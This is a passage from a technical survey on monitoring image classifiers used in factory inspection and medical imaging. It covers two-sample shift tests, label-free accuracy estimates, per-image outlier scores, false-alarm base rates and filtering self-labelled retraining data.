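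Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 500 images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected 87% of the strongest rotations and zooms but 10% of the faintest noise. They detected the removal of images from one class 33% of the time. When only 10% of the images were altered, they detected the shift 44% of the time on average. A new defect type on a factory line would appear in far fewer than 10% of the images.

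The tests also detected some harmless shifts. MNIST's test images differed significantly from its training images because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In a set of images showing 100 objects from all sides, the tests detected a difference between views at 0 to 175 degrees and views at 180 to 355 degrees, but the classifier recognised both equally well.

### What later studies changed

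Roschewitz and colleagues found that monitoring only a model's outputs, which *Failing Loudly* gave engineers good reason to do, works for one kind of change and fails for another. In their experiments on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, tests on the outputs were best at detecting a change in how common the disease was, while tests on backbone features detected fewer than half of these changes. Tests on features were better at detecting a change in the mix of scanners. With 250 mammography examinations, MMD on the features of any trained backbone detected at least 80% of these scanner changes, compared with 25% for tests on the outputs.

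They therefore added one MMD test on features to the KS tests on the outputs. With nine outputs, this makes ten tests with a threshold of 0.005 each, only slightly stricter than without the MMD test. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift in more than 80% of cases.

After an alarm, their method also identifies the kind of shift. It estimates the new class mix from the outputs, resamples the reference set to match it and repeats the tests. If the difference in features disappears, the class mix explains the alarm. With 500 images, the method identified the right kind of shift more than 80% of the time on average, both when the class mix had changed and when the scanners had changed. It would be less reliable in a factory, where 500 images would contain only about five defects from which to estimate the class mix.

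In a later comparison on 130,486 retinal photographs, a classifier trained to tell the batches apart did better overall than KS tests on outputs and an MMD that learns its own similarity measure (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*). After training on 1,000 images from each distribution, the classifier detected a change in image quality 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500.

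The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues counted the classifier's training images as part of the batch, while Koch and colleagues counted them separately. The method works well with enough images, and factories have plenty of unlabelled ones. In retinal photographs, where people can't see a patient's sex, the classifier detected a change in the share of women only 79% of the time, even with 30,000 training images. A line that photographs one part per second produces that many images in just over eight hours.

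The classifier has to be good enough to find the difference. With 500 test images, a four-layer network detected the change in quality 18% of the time, compared with 100% for a ResNet-50. With 100 test images, shrinking them from 512 to 96 pixels cut the detection rate from 81% to 45%. Shrinking would probably make fine scratches harder to detect too.

In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried the tests in two open-source libraries on aerial photographs. The accuracy of their ResNet-18, which started from ImageNet weights, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on photographs from another collection. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves where KS takes the largest gap, detected this shift consistently with as few as 16 images. Other tests needed larger batches, and the ranking of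 the tests changed with the network and the target images. DataEval also recommends the Cramér–von Mises test for slow, diffuse changes such as a camera drifting out of calibration. Almansour and Tonguz measured detection on shifted batches, so a test that gives too many false alarms would also have done well.

### Whether ImageNet features register the right changes

A test on backbone features can detect a shift only if the features encode it. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ResNet-50 backbones with random weights, ImageNet weights trained on labels, weights from the diagnostic task, and self-supervised weights from either ImageNet or medical images. When the share of women in one chest X-ray set fell from 44% to 25%, tests using the backbones trained on labels missed the change even with large batches. Tests using the self-supervised backbones detected changes of this kind 85% of the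 time with 250 images and every time with 1,000. In some cases, the self-supervised ImageNet weights did better than the self-supervised medical ones.

Training on labels teaches a network to ignore whatever doesn't help separate the classes, which can include the change that the shift test needs to detect. An engineer can therefore use a self-supervised backbone for the test, even if the inspection model uses a different one. The backbone doesn't need to be pretrained on inspection images.

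However, a change of scanner or patient affects the whole image, while a defect may cover a tiny part of it. A ResNet-50 averages its features over a 7 by 7 grid of cells, so a scratch that falls in one cell has only 1/49 of the weight in the average. Comparing the cells separately would preserve more of the scratch's signal. A test that uses frozen ImageNet features might also miss failures that have moved from one part of the wafer to another, because those features did poorly on rim patterns in the WaferGuard comparison.

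Before the trial begins, the engineer can measure which defect types the test detects with the features. For example, they can replace 5% of a development batch with images of a defect type that the reference doesn't contain, and run the test on many such batches. If the test raises alarms no more often than its false alarm rate, a lack of alarms on the line is no evidence that this defect type is absent.

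### Evidence from factory images

Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues, in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering and Audi, warn that small changes in the production environment can harm a model. The harm varies widely. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and changes of colour and perspective to factory images, PatchCore's image AUROC fell from 0.916 to 0.744, and RD4AD's fell from 0.907 to 0.486, no better than guessing. Real changes in background, lighting and camera angle on images of engine blades lowered PatchCore's score by only 0.016 and RD4AD's by 0.037. A sensitive two-sample test could detect a shift in both cases, despite the difference in harm.

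*Supervising The Supervisor* (Banf and Steinhagen, 2022) describes the most direct test on inspection images, a monitor for a steel-surface classifier. The monitor is designed to detect only new types of defect that the classifier passes as good. The classifier is a MobileNet with a frozen ImageNet backbone and a new head, whose second-last layer outputs 1,024 features per image. The monitor stores these features for the good training images and fits an isolation forest to them.

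An isolation forest consists of random decision trees, here 100. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cut-off at random and splits the data, until the images are alone in their branches. An unusual image ends up alone after few splits. The outlier score of an image $x$ is

$$S(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(m)},$$

where $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of splits it takes to isolate $x$ and $c(m)$ is the number expected for a sample of $m$ images. A score near 1 marks an outlier and a score near 0.5 an ordinary image. The monitor flags a part that the classifier has passed if its score is more than 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median score of the good training images. (The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median.) An engineer then inspects the flagged parts and retrains the classifier if a new defect type has appeared.

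Banf and Steinhagen tested the monitor on two public collections of 1,800 and 1,360 images of hot-rolled steel. Neither collection includes good steel, so in each experiment one defect type stood in for good steel, another was the known defect, and the rest were the new defects. The last column is the first figure multiplied by the share that the monitor failed to flag.

| "Good" type and known defect | New defects passed as good | Of these, flagged by the monitor | New defects that escaped both |
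|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion, scratches | 58% | 99% | 0.6% |
| Patches, crazing | 62% | 77% | 14% |
| Inclusion, crazing | 36% | 99% | 0.4% |
| Inclusion, patches | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Rolled-in scale, crazing | 82% | 100% | 0% |
| Roll printing, iron sheet ash | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Roll printing, inclusion | 31% | 76% | 7% |
| Red iron sheet, scratches | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| Oxide scale (temperature system), oxide scale (plate system) | 41% | 99% | 0.4% |
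| Iron sheet ash, oxide scale (plate system) | 58% | 97% | 2% |

On average, the monitor caught 95% of the missed defects in the first collection (the top five rows) and 82% in the second. The classifiers had scored at least 98% on their training and validation images, so the development results gave no sign that they would miss between a third and four fifths of the new defects. Features from a frozen backbone pretrained on photographs, passed through a trained layer, evidently contain enough information to separate most steel defects from one another. When that layer produced 8 numbers per image instead of 1,024, the classifier did about as well but the monitor typically did poorly.

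These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work on a line. The test used a single defect type with a consistent texture to represent good steel. That texture varies less than the steel a mill ships, which makes outliers easier to find. Every new image in the test showed a defect, whereas nearly all images on a line would show good steel. The paper doesn't report how many ordinary parts the threshold would flag.

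Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests compared the outlier scores of "good" training images with those of "good" test images, where nothing had changed. The difference was still significant at the 5% level in all five experiments on the first collection, with p-values below 0.00002, and in three of the five on the second. Both the trained layer and the forest had learned from the training images, so ordinary new images looked unusual by comparison. On a production line, this test would have raised a false alarm from the first day. The remedy is to use reference images that neither the classifier nor the forest trained on.

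### Tests that look only for harmful shift

A statistically significant shift may not affect a model's performance. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three real datasets at IBM and found significant drift in the inputs and predictions, while the model's performance stayed stable. Their data were not images, but alarms for harmless shifts are also a problem on a production line, where someone has to respond to each one.

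Rabanser and colleagues suggest a check that needs a few labels. The classifier that separates the batches selects the images it is most certain come from the line, a person labels them, and the engineer measures the inspection model's accuracy on them. If the accuracy is much lower than in development, the shift is harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the batch.

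An engineer can also reproduce the shift on images that already have labels. If line images have become 10% darker, the engineer can darken the labelled development images by 10% and measure recall again. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, and that reproducing it correctly requires knowing which. On a steel line, images may darken because the lamp is ageing or because the steel is darker. Dimming the development images reproduces the effect of an ageing lamp, but not necessarily that of darker steel, which may scatter light differently around a scratch.

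Some tests try to ignore harmless shifts. The simplest monitors the model's uncertainty, for example with a KS test on the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. According to DataEval, a lighting change that leaves the model confident won't raise an alarm. But the test can miss harmful shifts because a model can be confident and wrong, as a classifier may be when it passes a defect type that was absent from its training data.

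*Detectron*, a method by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, takes a less obvious route:

1. Train a new copy of the model to give the right labels on the training images and to disagree with the deployed model on the line batch. Agreement on the training images takes priority, because the whole line batch together counts for less than one training image.
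2. Train further copies, up to five in total, each on the line images where no earlier copy has managed to disagree. Record the share of the batch on which some copy disagreed.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times with unused development images in place of the line batch, to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the line batch is higher than in 95% of these repeats.

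If copies of the deployed model can easily give different answers for a line image while still getting the training images right, the training images don't determine the answer, and the deployed model's decisions on such parts are partly arbitrary.

The method needs the training images and a lot of computing each time. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which avoids both requirements. D3M replaces the model's last layer with one that learns a range of plausible weights. It draws many versions of this layer, records the largest disagreement between any version and the average model, and compares that with the same figure for development images. The engineer has to train the inspection model with this layer from the start.

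The table shows the share of harmful shifts that each test detected. CIFAR-10.1 is a close remake of CIFAR-10's test images, and the tissue slides come from hospitals that contributed no training images.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Tissue slides, 10 images | Tissue slides, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
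| Classifier trained to tell the batches apart | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| *Detectron* (entropy version) | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Both newer tests detected shifts in small batches far better than the older tests. The comparison favours D3M because it used a 10% false alarm rate, while Ginsberg and colleagues reported the other tests' figures at 5%. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on a set of heart-disease records.

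There is less evidence that these tests ignore harmless shifts than that they detect harmful ones. Ginsberg and colleagues used only harmful shifts in their main experiments. D3M was also tested on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where a model trained on earlier records lost little or no performance. D3M raised few alarms on these records, and fewer than the older methods.

*Suitability Filter* (2025) tests directly for a loss of accuracy by combining several signals from unlabelled images into one decision. On a benchmark of satellite images, it detected every loss of more than three percentage points. A factory would need to repeat this evaluation on its own parts and rare defects.

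Rare defects limit tests for harmful shift as much as tests for any shift. *Detectron* has the advantage of working with 50 images or fewer, but at a defect rate of 1%, 61% of 50-image batches contain no defect. On those batches, the test can only measure how the model handles good parts.

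## Estimating accuracy without labels and flagging single images

An alarm from a batch test shows that the line images have changed, but not how much accuracy the model has lost or which parts a person should check. Several methods estimate the drop in accuracy from unlabelled line images, and others score each image as it arrives.

### Reading accuracy off the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence in an image is the highest of its class probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.8, so its average confidence over a batch equals its accuracy. But most neural networks are overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar et al., 2021) found that average confidence overestimates accuracy on changed images, such as sketches of ImageNet's classes.

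They proposed using the difference of confidences instead. It takes the fall in average confidence between the two batches as the loss in accuracy:

$$\text{acc}_{line} \approx \text{acc}_{dev} - (\text{conf}_{dev} - \text{conf}_{line}).$$

Any overconfidence that is the same on both batches cancels out.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

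1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled development images that it didn't train on.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these images with a confidence above it equals the accuracy.
3. Take the share of line images above the same threshold as the accuracy on the line.

Suppose the model gets 920 of 1,000 development images right. If 80 of the 1,000 have confidence below 0.71, the threshold is 0.71. These needn't be the 80 images the model got wrong, because only the counts have to match. If 280 of 2,000 images from the production line have confidence below 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 86%.

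| | Development | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | unknown |
| Average confidence | 95% | 91% |
| Share with confidence above 0.71 | 92% | 86% |

From the same outputs, average confidence estimates accuracy at 91%, the difference of confidences at 88% and ATC at 86%. Without labels, we can't tell which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

Importance weighting, which Leest and colleagues describe, reuses the labelled development images and gives more weight to the kinds that are common on the line. Suppose 10% of the development images are dim, and the model is right on 70% of the dim images and 95% of the bright ones, or 92.5% overall. If half the line images are dim, the estimated accuracy falls to 82.5%. Weighting can't account for kinds of image that the development set doesn't contain.

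The distances used in batch tests are a poor substitute for these methods. Guillory and colleagues tried to predict accuracy loss from several such distances, including MMD, and on natural shifts the distances did worse than average confidence. An MMD twice as large doesn't mean the model has lost twice as much accuracy.

### Agreement between models

Another approach compares several networks. In its simplest form, an engineer trains the same network twice from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of production-line images on which the two disagree. This works on familiar images if the networks' combined predictions are well calibrated. It misses mistakes that both networks make, and networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights often get the same images wrong, as Neyshabur and colleagues found.

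Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that doesn't need it to equal accuracy. They plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on familiar images against the agreement of the same pairs on shifted images. On many shifts the points fell on a straight line, and the networks' accuracies fell on nearly the same line. Fitting the line needs no labels from the shifted images. The engineer then applies it to the accuracy:

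$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{line}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{dev}) + b .$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, which brings the points closer to a straight line, and $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept from the agreement plot. For satellite photographs, Baek and colleagues found $a = 0.954$ and $b = -0.121$. With these values, a network that is 90% accurate on familiar images should be 86.5% accurate on the shifted ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 85.5%, so the estimate is one point too high.

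The method needs many networks. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most shifts, although a factory could use the networks from its pilot. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for simpler classifiers such as linear models, so it is unclear whether they would match for heads trained on a frozen backbone.

### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Suppose two factories have the same model, the same development images and the same line images. In 20% of the line images, the parts have a bluish film that never appeared in development, and the model passes all of these parts. In one factory the film washes off, and in the other it is a coating fault. If the model is right about everything else, its accuracy is 100% in the first factory and 80% in the second. Any label-free method receives identical data from both factories, so it must give the same estimate for each and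 be wrong by at least ten percentage points in one of them.

Garg and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. If someone could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels, they could make the model reject the parts with the film and check whether its accuracy rose, which would reveal the labels.

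Each method therefore relies on an assumption that may be false on the line. The difference of confidences assumes that the model stays overconfident by the same amount. ATC assumes that the number of low-confidence images still matches the number of errors. Importance weighting assumes that an image's correct label doesn't depend on whether it comes from development or the line, and that the development data include every kind of image found on the line. A concept shift, such as a tighter tolerance for scratches, lowers accuracy without changing any of the estimates.

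If the points for agreement between networks don't fall close to a straight line, an engineer at least has reason to distrust the accuracy estimate. On six of the eight shifts that Baek and colleagues report in detail, a line fitted the agreement points almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.97). The fit was poor on tissue slides from new hospitals (0.23) and on wildlife photographs from new camera traps (0.42), and accuracy didn't follow a line there either.

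### Tests on realistic shifts

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared average confidence with an optimal-transport method, which finds the smallest change that turns the model's predicted probabilities into the class mix of the training labels and uses the size of that change as the estimated error rate. As the mix of predicted classes drifted, average confidence became less reliable, while most of the transport method's estimates were off by less than ten percentage points.

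On a production line, the accuracy of such a method depends on its reference mix of defective and defect-free images. If half the training images show defects but only 1% of the line images do, turning one mix into the other means moving 49% of the probability, so the method would estimate a 49% error rate even for a perfect model. The engineer has to replace the training mix with the line's defect rate, which may be uncertain.

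*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 18 distribution shifts in everyday, satellite and handwritten-digit images. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

| Method | All 18 shifts | Satellite images | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
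| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 | 6.0 | 25.1 |
| ATC | 8.5 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 | 8.8 | 13.8 |
| FRAP, their own method | 6.5 | 3.4 | 12.4 |

The ranking depends on the images. ATC was off by 2.6 points on satellite photographs, the set most like surface inspection, and by 5.4 to 11.1 points on four datasets where the mix of subtypes within each class changes, as it does when a new kind of scratch appears in a factory. The difference of confidences was no better than average confidence overall, which contradicts the earlier result of Guillory and colleagues on ImageNet.

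FRAP combines the model's probabilities with CLIP's, then applies a threshold as ATC does. With random numbers in place of CLIP's probabilities, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, so CLIP's knowledge reduced the error by about 1.6 points. The reduction would probably be smaller on wafer maps, which CLIP classified little better than chance in *SemiFA*'s test.

ATC's error can vary even between small shifts of the same kind. In *ALSA* (2025), ATC was off by 1.3 points on one remake of CIFAR-10's test images and by 4.6 on another. Li and colleagues measured an error of 12.0 for ATC on natural variants of CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because they included networks saved at different stages of training. Garg and colleagues reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, but in the 2026 comparison its average error was only about a third smaller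 than that of the difference of confidences.

When agreement between models on shifted data was linearly related to their agreement on the original data, Baek and colleagues predicted accuracy to within two percentage points on average. That is too coarse for factory inspection, because at a 1% defect rate a model can go from catching every defect to missing them all while its accuracy drops by only one point.

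An engineer can estimate escapes more directly by adding up the defect probabilities of the passed parts. If the model passes 9,900 parts with an average defect probability of 0.2%, the expected number of escapes is about 20. If it also rejects 100 parts with an average defect probability of 80%, about 80 are defective and the estimated recall is 80%. But these estimates are right only if the probabilities are calibrated for the parts on the line. If the model passes 20 parts with a new type of defect and gives each a defect probability of 0.1%, the expected number of escapes rises by only 0.02, while the true number rises by 20.

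### Four ways to score a single image

To decide which parts a person should check, an engineer needs a score for each image and a threshold beyond which the image counts as unusual.

The simplest score is the network's maximum confidence, and images with a low value are flagged. But a network can also be confident about things it never trained on. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) gives examples in which a network confidently misclassified people's ages, pet breeds and animal species that were missing from the training images.

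The energy score uses the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. These outputs are called logits. With logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for $K$ classes, the score is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. A high energy marks an unusual image. Suppose a two-class model gives one image logits of 10 and 2, and another 4 and −4. The difference is 8 in both cases, so the confidence is the same, 0.9997. The energies are −10 and −4. The second image matches neither class strongly, and only the energy score registers this.

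But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that unusual images have small logits. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves its probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine their overall level. The engineer has to test whether the energy separates known unusual images from normal ones.

The remaining two scores compare an image's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features $z$ lie from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, relative to the normal spread:

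$$d(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another of 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first and 25 in the second. With 2,048 features and 500 training images, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the engineer must first reduce the number of features or simplify the matrix.

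The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the $k$-th most similar training image. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average, so it suits a class such as "good" that covers several part types. It works badly for rare defects if $k$ is too large. With five cracks in the training set and $k = 10$, the tenth neighbour of an ordinary crack can't be another crack, so the image may look unusual.

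The scores differ in what they need from the network:

| Score | What it needs | Works with an untouched pretrained backbone? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | A head trained on the inspection classes | Only after training a head |
| Energy | A head trained on the inspection classes | Only after training a head |
| Mahalanobis distance | Features and class labels | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | Features only | Yes |

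None of the four strictly requires a fine-tuned backbone. The first two scores in the table need only a trained head on a frozen backbone, although they inherit any weakness of the frozen features. The original ImageNet head doesn't help, because its confidence across 1,000 classes of everyday objects is normally low for images of steel strip.

A feature-based score can use features from the fine-tuned inspection model or from the backbone before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned features separate the known defects better, but fine-tuning may have removed the information that distinguishes a new defect, as probably happened in the 8-output version of Banf and Steinhagen's steel monitor. A cautious design would score each image both ways and compare the results on defect types held out of training.

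### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one image in 1,000 is unusual, and a detector flags 95% of the unusual images and 5% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unusual ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

If such a detector's scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.99, which would look excellent in a publication. The next table shows the same detector at higher thresholds, on a line that photographs one part per second for eight hours, or 28,800 parts.

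| False alarm rate | Unusual images flagged | Flags per shift | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1,466 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 312 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 45 | 37% |

A reviewer could handle 45 flags per shift, but the detector would then miss about two in five unusual parts. The number of flags people can check therefore sets the threshold in practice, and comparing detectors at that number of flags is more useful than comparing them by AUROC.

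Setting a threshold for a 0.1% false alarm rate also takes a lot of data. If the threshold is set using 10,000 ordinary images that the network didn't train on, only ten of them score above it, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly double the target.

A test set with a much higher share of defects than production can hide how many flags would be false. *Efficient Patch-Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling* fitted an anomaly detector to 700 normal wafer maps and tested it on 150 normal and 18,508 defective ones. On this mix, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would be right in 99.96% of its flags. The 150 normal maps are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 2%. If one image in 1,000 were unusual, a 2% rate would make more than 95% of flags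 wrong. The study used another 18,507 defective maps to help choose its threshold, and few factories have such examples of faults they haven't met.

### Camera and flash faults in a press shop

Some unusual images come from a broken camera or lamp. Jin and colleagues tested whether software could detect such hardware faults at a German carmaker. They had 6,131 photographs of pressed parts from three types of camera, 3,345 of normal parts and 2,786 of defective ones. They kept 80% as the reference and altered the rest to imitate six hardware problems: salt-and-pepper noise, random noise, two kinds of blur, too little light and too much light. Factory experts helped make the imitations realistic.

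Their method tested images in batches, applying KS tests or MMD to a network's features or outputs. When run on all the test photographs, the KS tests detected all six faults with every reduction. MMD on the class probabilities missed the overexposed images (p = 0.40). No combination raised an alarm on unaltered photographs.

They then reduced the batch size and ran KS tests on the class probabilities. The entries are p-values, and the alarm threshold is again 0.05.

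| Photographs in the batch | Salt-and-pepper noise | Motion blur | Underexposed | Overexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Overexposure was the hardest fault to detect, requiring 600 photographs. Jin and colleagues suggest that it changed the images less than the other faults did. This figure is rough because the results seem to come from single draws. Motion blur, for example, raised an alarm with 50 photographs but not with 100.

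The tests also detected a batch from a camera type missing from the reference, and a batch of only faulty parts. Both are extreme changes, and the team altered whole batches in the fault experiments. A flash that fails on one photograph in a hundred would be much harder to detect this way.

A score for each image suits that case better. For the faults in this study, waiting for 600 photographs at one part per second would mean ten minutes of decisions on bad images before the alarm. The score can be simple. If normal photographs have a mean brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 4, one taken without flash might have a brightness of 60. That is 15 standard deviations below the mean, so a fixed limit catches it immediately and almost never rejects a normal image.

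### Rejecting ambiguous and unknown wafer maps

A wafer map classifier needs to reject maps that lie between two known classes and maps whose pattern belongs to none of them.

Chu and Chung's system handles maps that lie between known classes. It names one class if its confidence is at least 0.95. Below that, it names the two most likely classes if their patterns have similar shapes, and otherwise sends the map to an engineer for full review. To decide which classes are similar, Chu and Chung compute 23 measurements per map, such as the density of failures at different distances from the centre, then calculate how well the typical measurements of one class fit the maps of another.

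On WM-811K, the public wafer-map collection, a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights gave these results:

| Decision | Share of maps | First choice right | Right class among the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class, automatic | 94.2% | 99.75% | – |
| Two classes | 1.9% | 77.1% | 95.2% |
| Full review | 3.8% | 74.1% | 96.1% |

Six other backbones, also pretrained on ImageNet, decided between 92.1% and 94.7% of the maps automatically, with almost the same accuracy.

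The 99.75% accuracy may be lower for wafers with a defect pattern. About 80 of the roughly 32,600 automatic decisions were wrong, but only about 3,900 of the decisions were for maps with a defect pattern. If all the errors were on those maps, their error rate would be about 2%. The system also sent 23% of the patterned maps to a person or gave them two classes, compared with 3% of the maps without a pattern. Chu and Chung split the maps at random within each class instead of by lot, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

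A rule based only on confidence did almost as well on the automatic decisions, classifying 93.9% of maps with 99.76% accuracy. It offered two classes for 4.8% of the maps, but in three quarters of these pairs one option was "None", so the engineer had only one possible fault to consider. The shape rule always offered two named defects. Adding the two-class option lowered the cost per map from 0.081 to 0.066, assuming that a wrong automatic decision costs ten times as much as a full review and that checking two options costs a fifth as much as a full review. The saving depends on these costs, which didn't come from a real fab.

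Chu and Chung leave unknown patterns to future work. A confidence limit of 0.95 offers only partial protection against them.

*Online Open-World Wafer Defect Discovery using Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) lists four earlier methods that can flag a wafer map outside the known classes, and notes that none sorts the flagged maps into recurring groups. Its new system merges repeated maps with the same spatial pattern into a stored defect type, on the reasoning that a recurring pattern probably reflects an ongoing production fault.

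Grouping also eases the base-rate problem. If only 95 of 5,090 flags are correct, an engineer who checks them one by one will mostly see false alarms. But if those 95 all show the same new ring while the false alarms differ, the 95 form a group that stands out. Grouping doesn't help with a fault that occurs only once, or with false alarms that share a harmless cause such as a new chip layout.

### Keeping a model from retraining on its own mistakes

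Some factories regularly retrain their models on recent line images, using the model's own decisions as labels to save work, so wrong decisions become training data. Abbassi and colleagues tested a filter to prevent this on printed popsicle sticks and glass bottles, using a ResNet-18 that started from pretrained weights. They used 356 line images of sticks and 455 of bottles, all from periods when the model was doing badly.

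The filter first removes images with low confidence, after a correction for overconfidence. An isolation forest then removes images that look unlike the development images. The confidence check alone was weak. On the bottles, the model was wrong on about a third of the images, and the check removed only 7% of those. The full filter did much better:

| | Sticks | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among all line images | 24% | 33% |
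| Share of wrong labels removed by confidence alone | 30% | 7% |
| Share of wrong labels removed by the full filter | 63% | 83% |
| Share of correct labels removed by the full filter | 34% | 53% |
| Wrong labels among the images kept | 15% | 15% |

In *Trimming the Risk*, wrong labels that passed the filter made up 8.9% of all line images for the sticks and 5.5% for the bottles. The paper gives its main result as less than 9% of wrong labels kept, which is easy to misread, because the filter kept 37% of the wrong labels for the sticks and 17% for the bottles. About one label in seven in the retraining data was still wrong.

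Retraining on the filtered images gave these F1 scores, in per cent:

| Model | Sticks, development | Sticks, line | Bottles, development | Bottles, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all its own labels | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained after filtering | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

The reported improvement of up to 14% is the rise of 13.9 points on the sticks. The bottles gained 2.5 points, and for them the filter mainly prevented damage, because retraining on every label had lowered their score on the development images by 13 points. The score for sticks on development images fell by 5.2 points, more than it did without the filter, although the paper reports that the gains did not compromise the original results. The line scores also include images that the model had just retrained on.

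The stick model's score of 59.7 was still far below the 90% that the engineering team requires on validation images before it tries a model on the line. Domain experts traced the drop to a damaged ink dispenser in the printer, which smudged the prints and created a defect absent from the development images. For the bottles, they found that the camera exposure was poorly suited to the light in the plant and that there was a new defect, an open mark in the body of the bottle.

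Repairing the printer would have helped more than any retraining. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes most images of a new defect because they look unusual, so the retrained model can't learn to recognise it. The discarded images are the most likely to show a new fault, so an engineer should check them before the next round of training.
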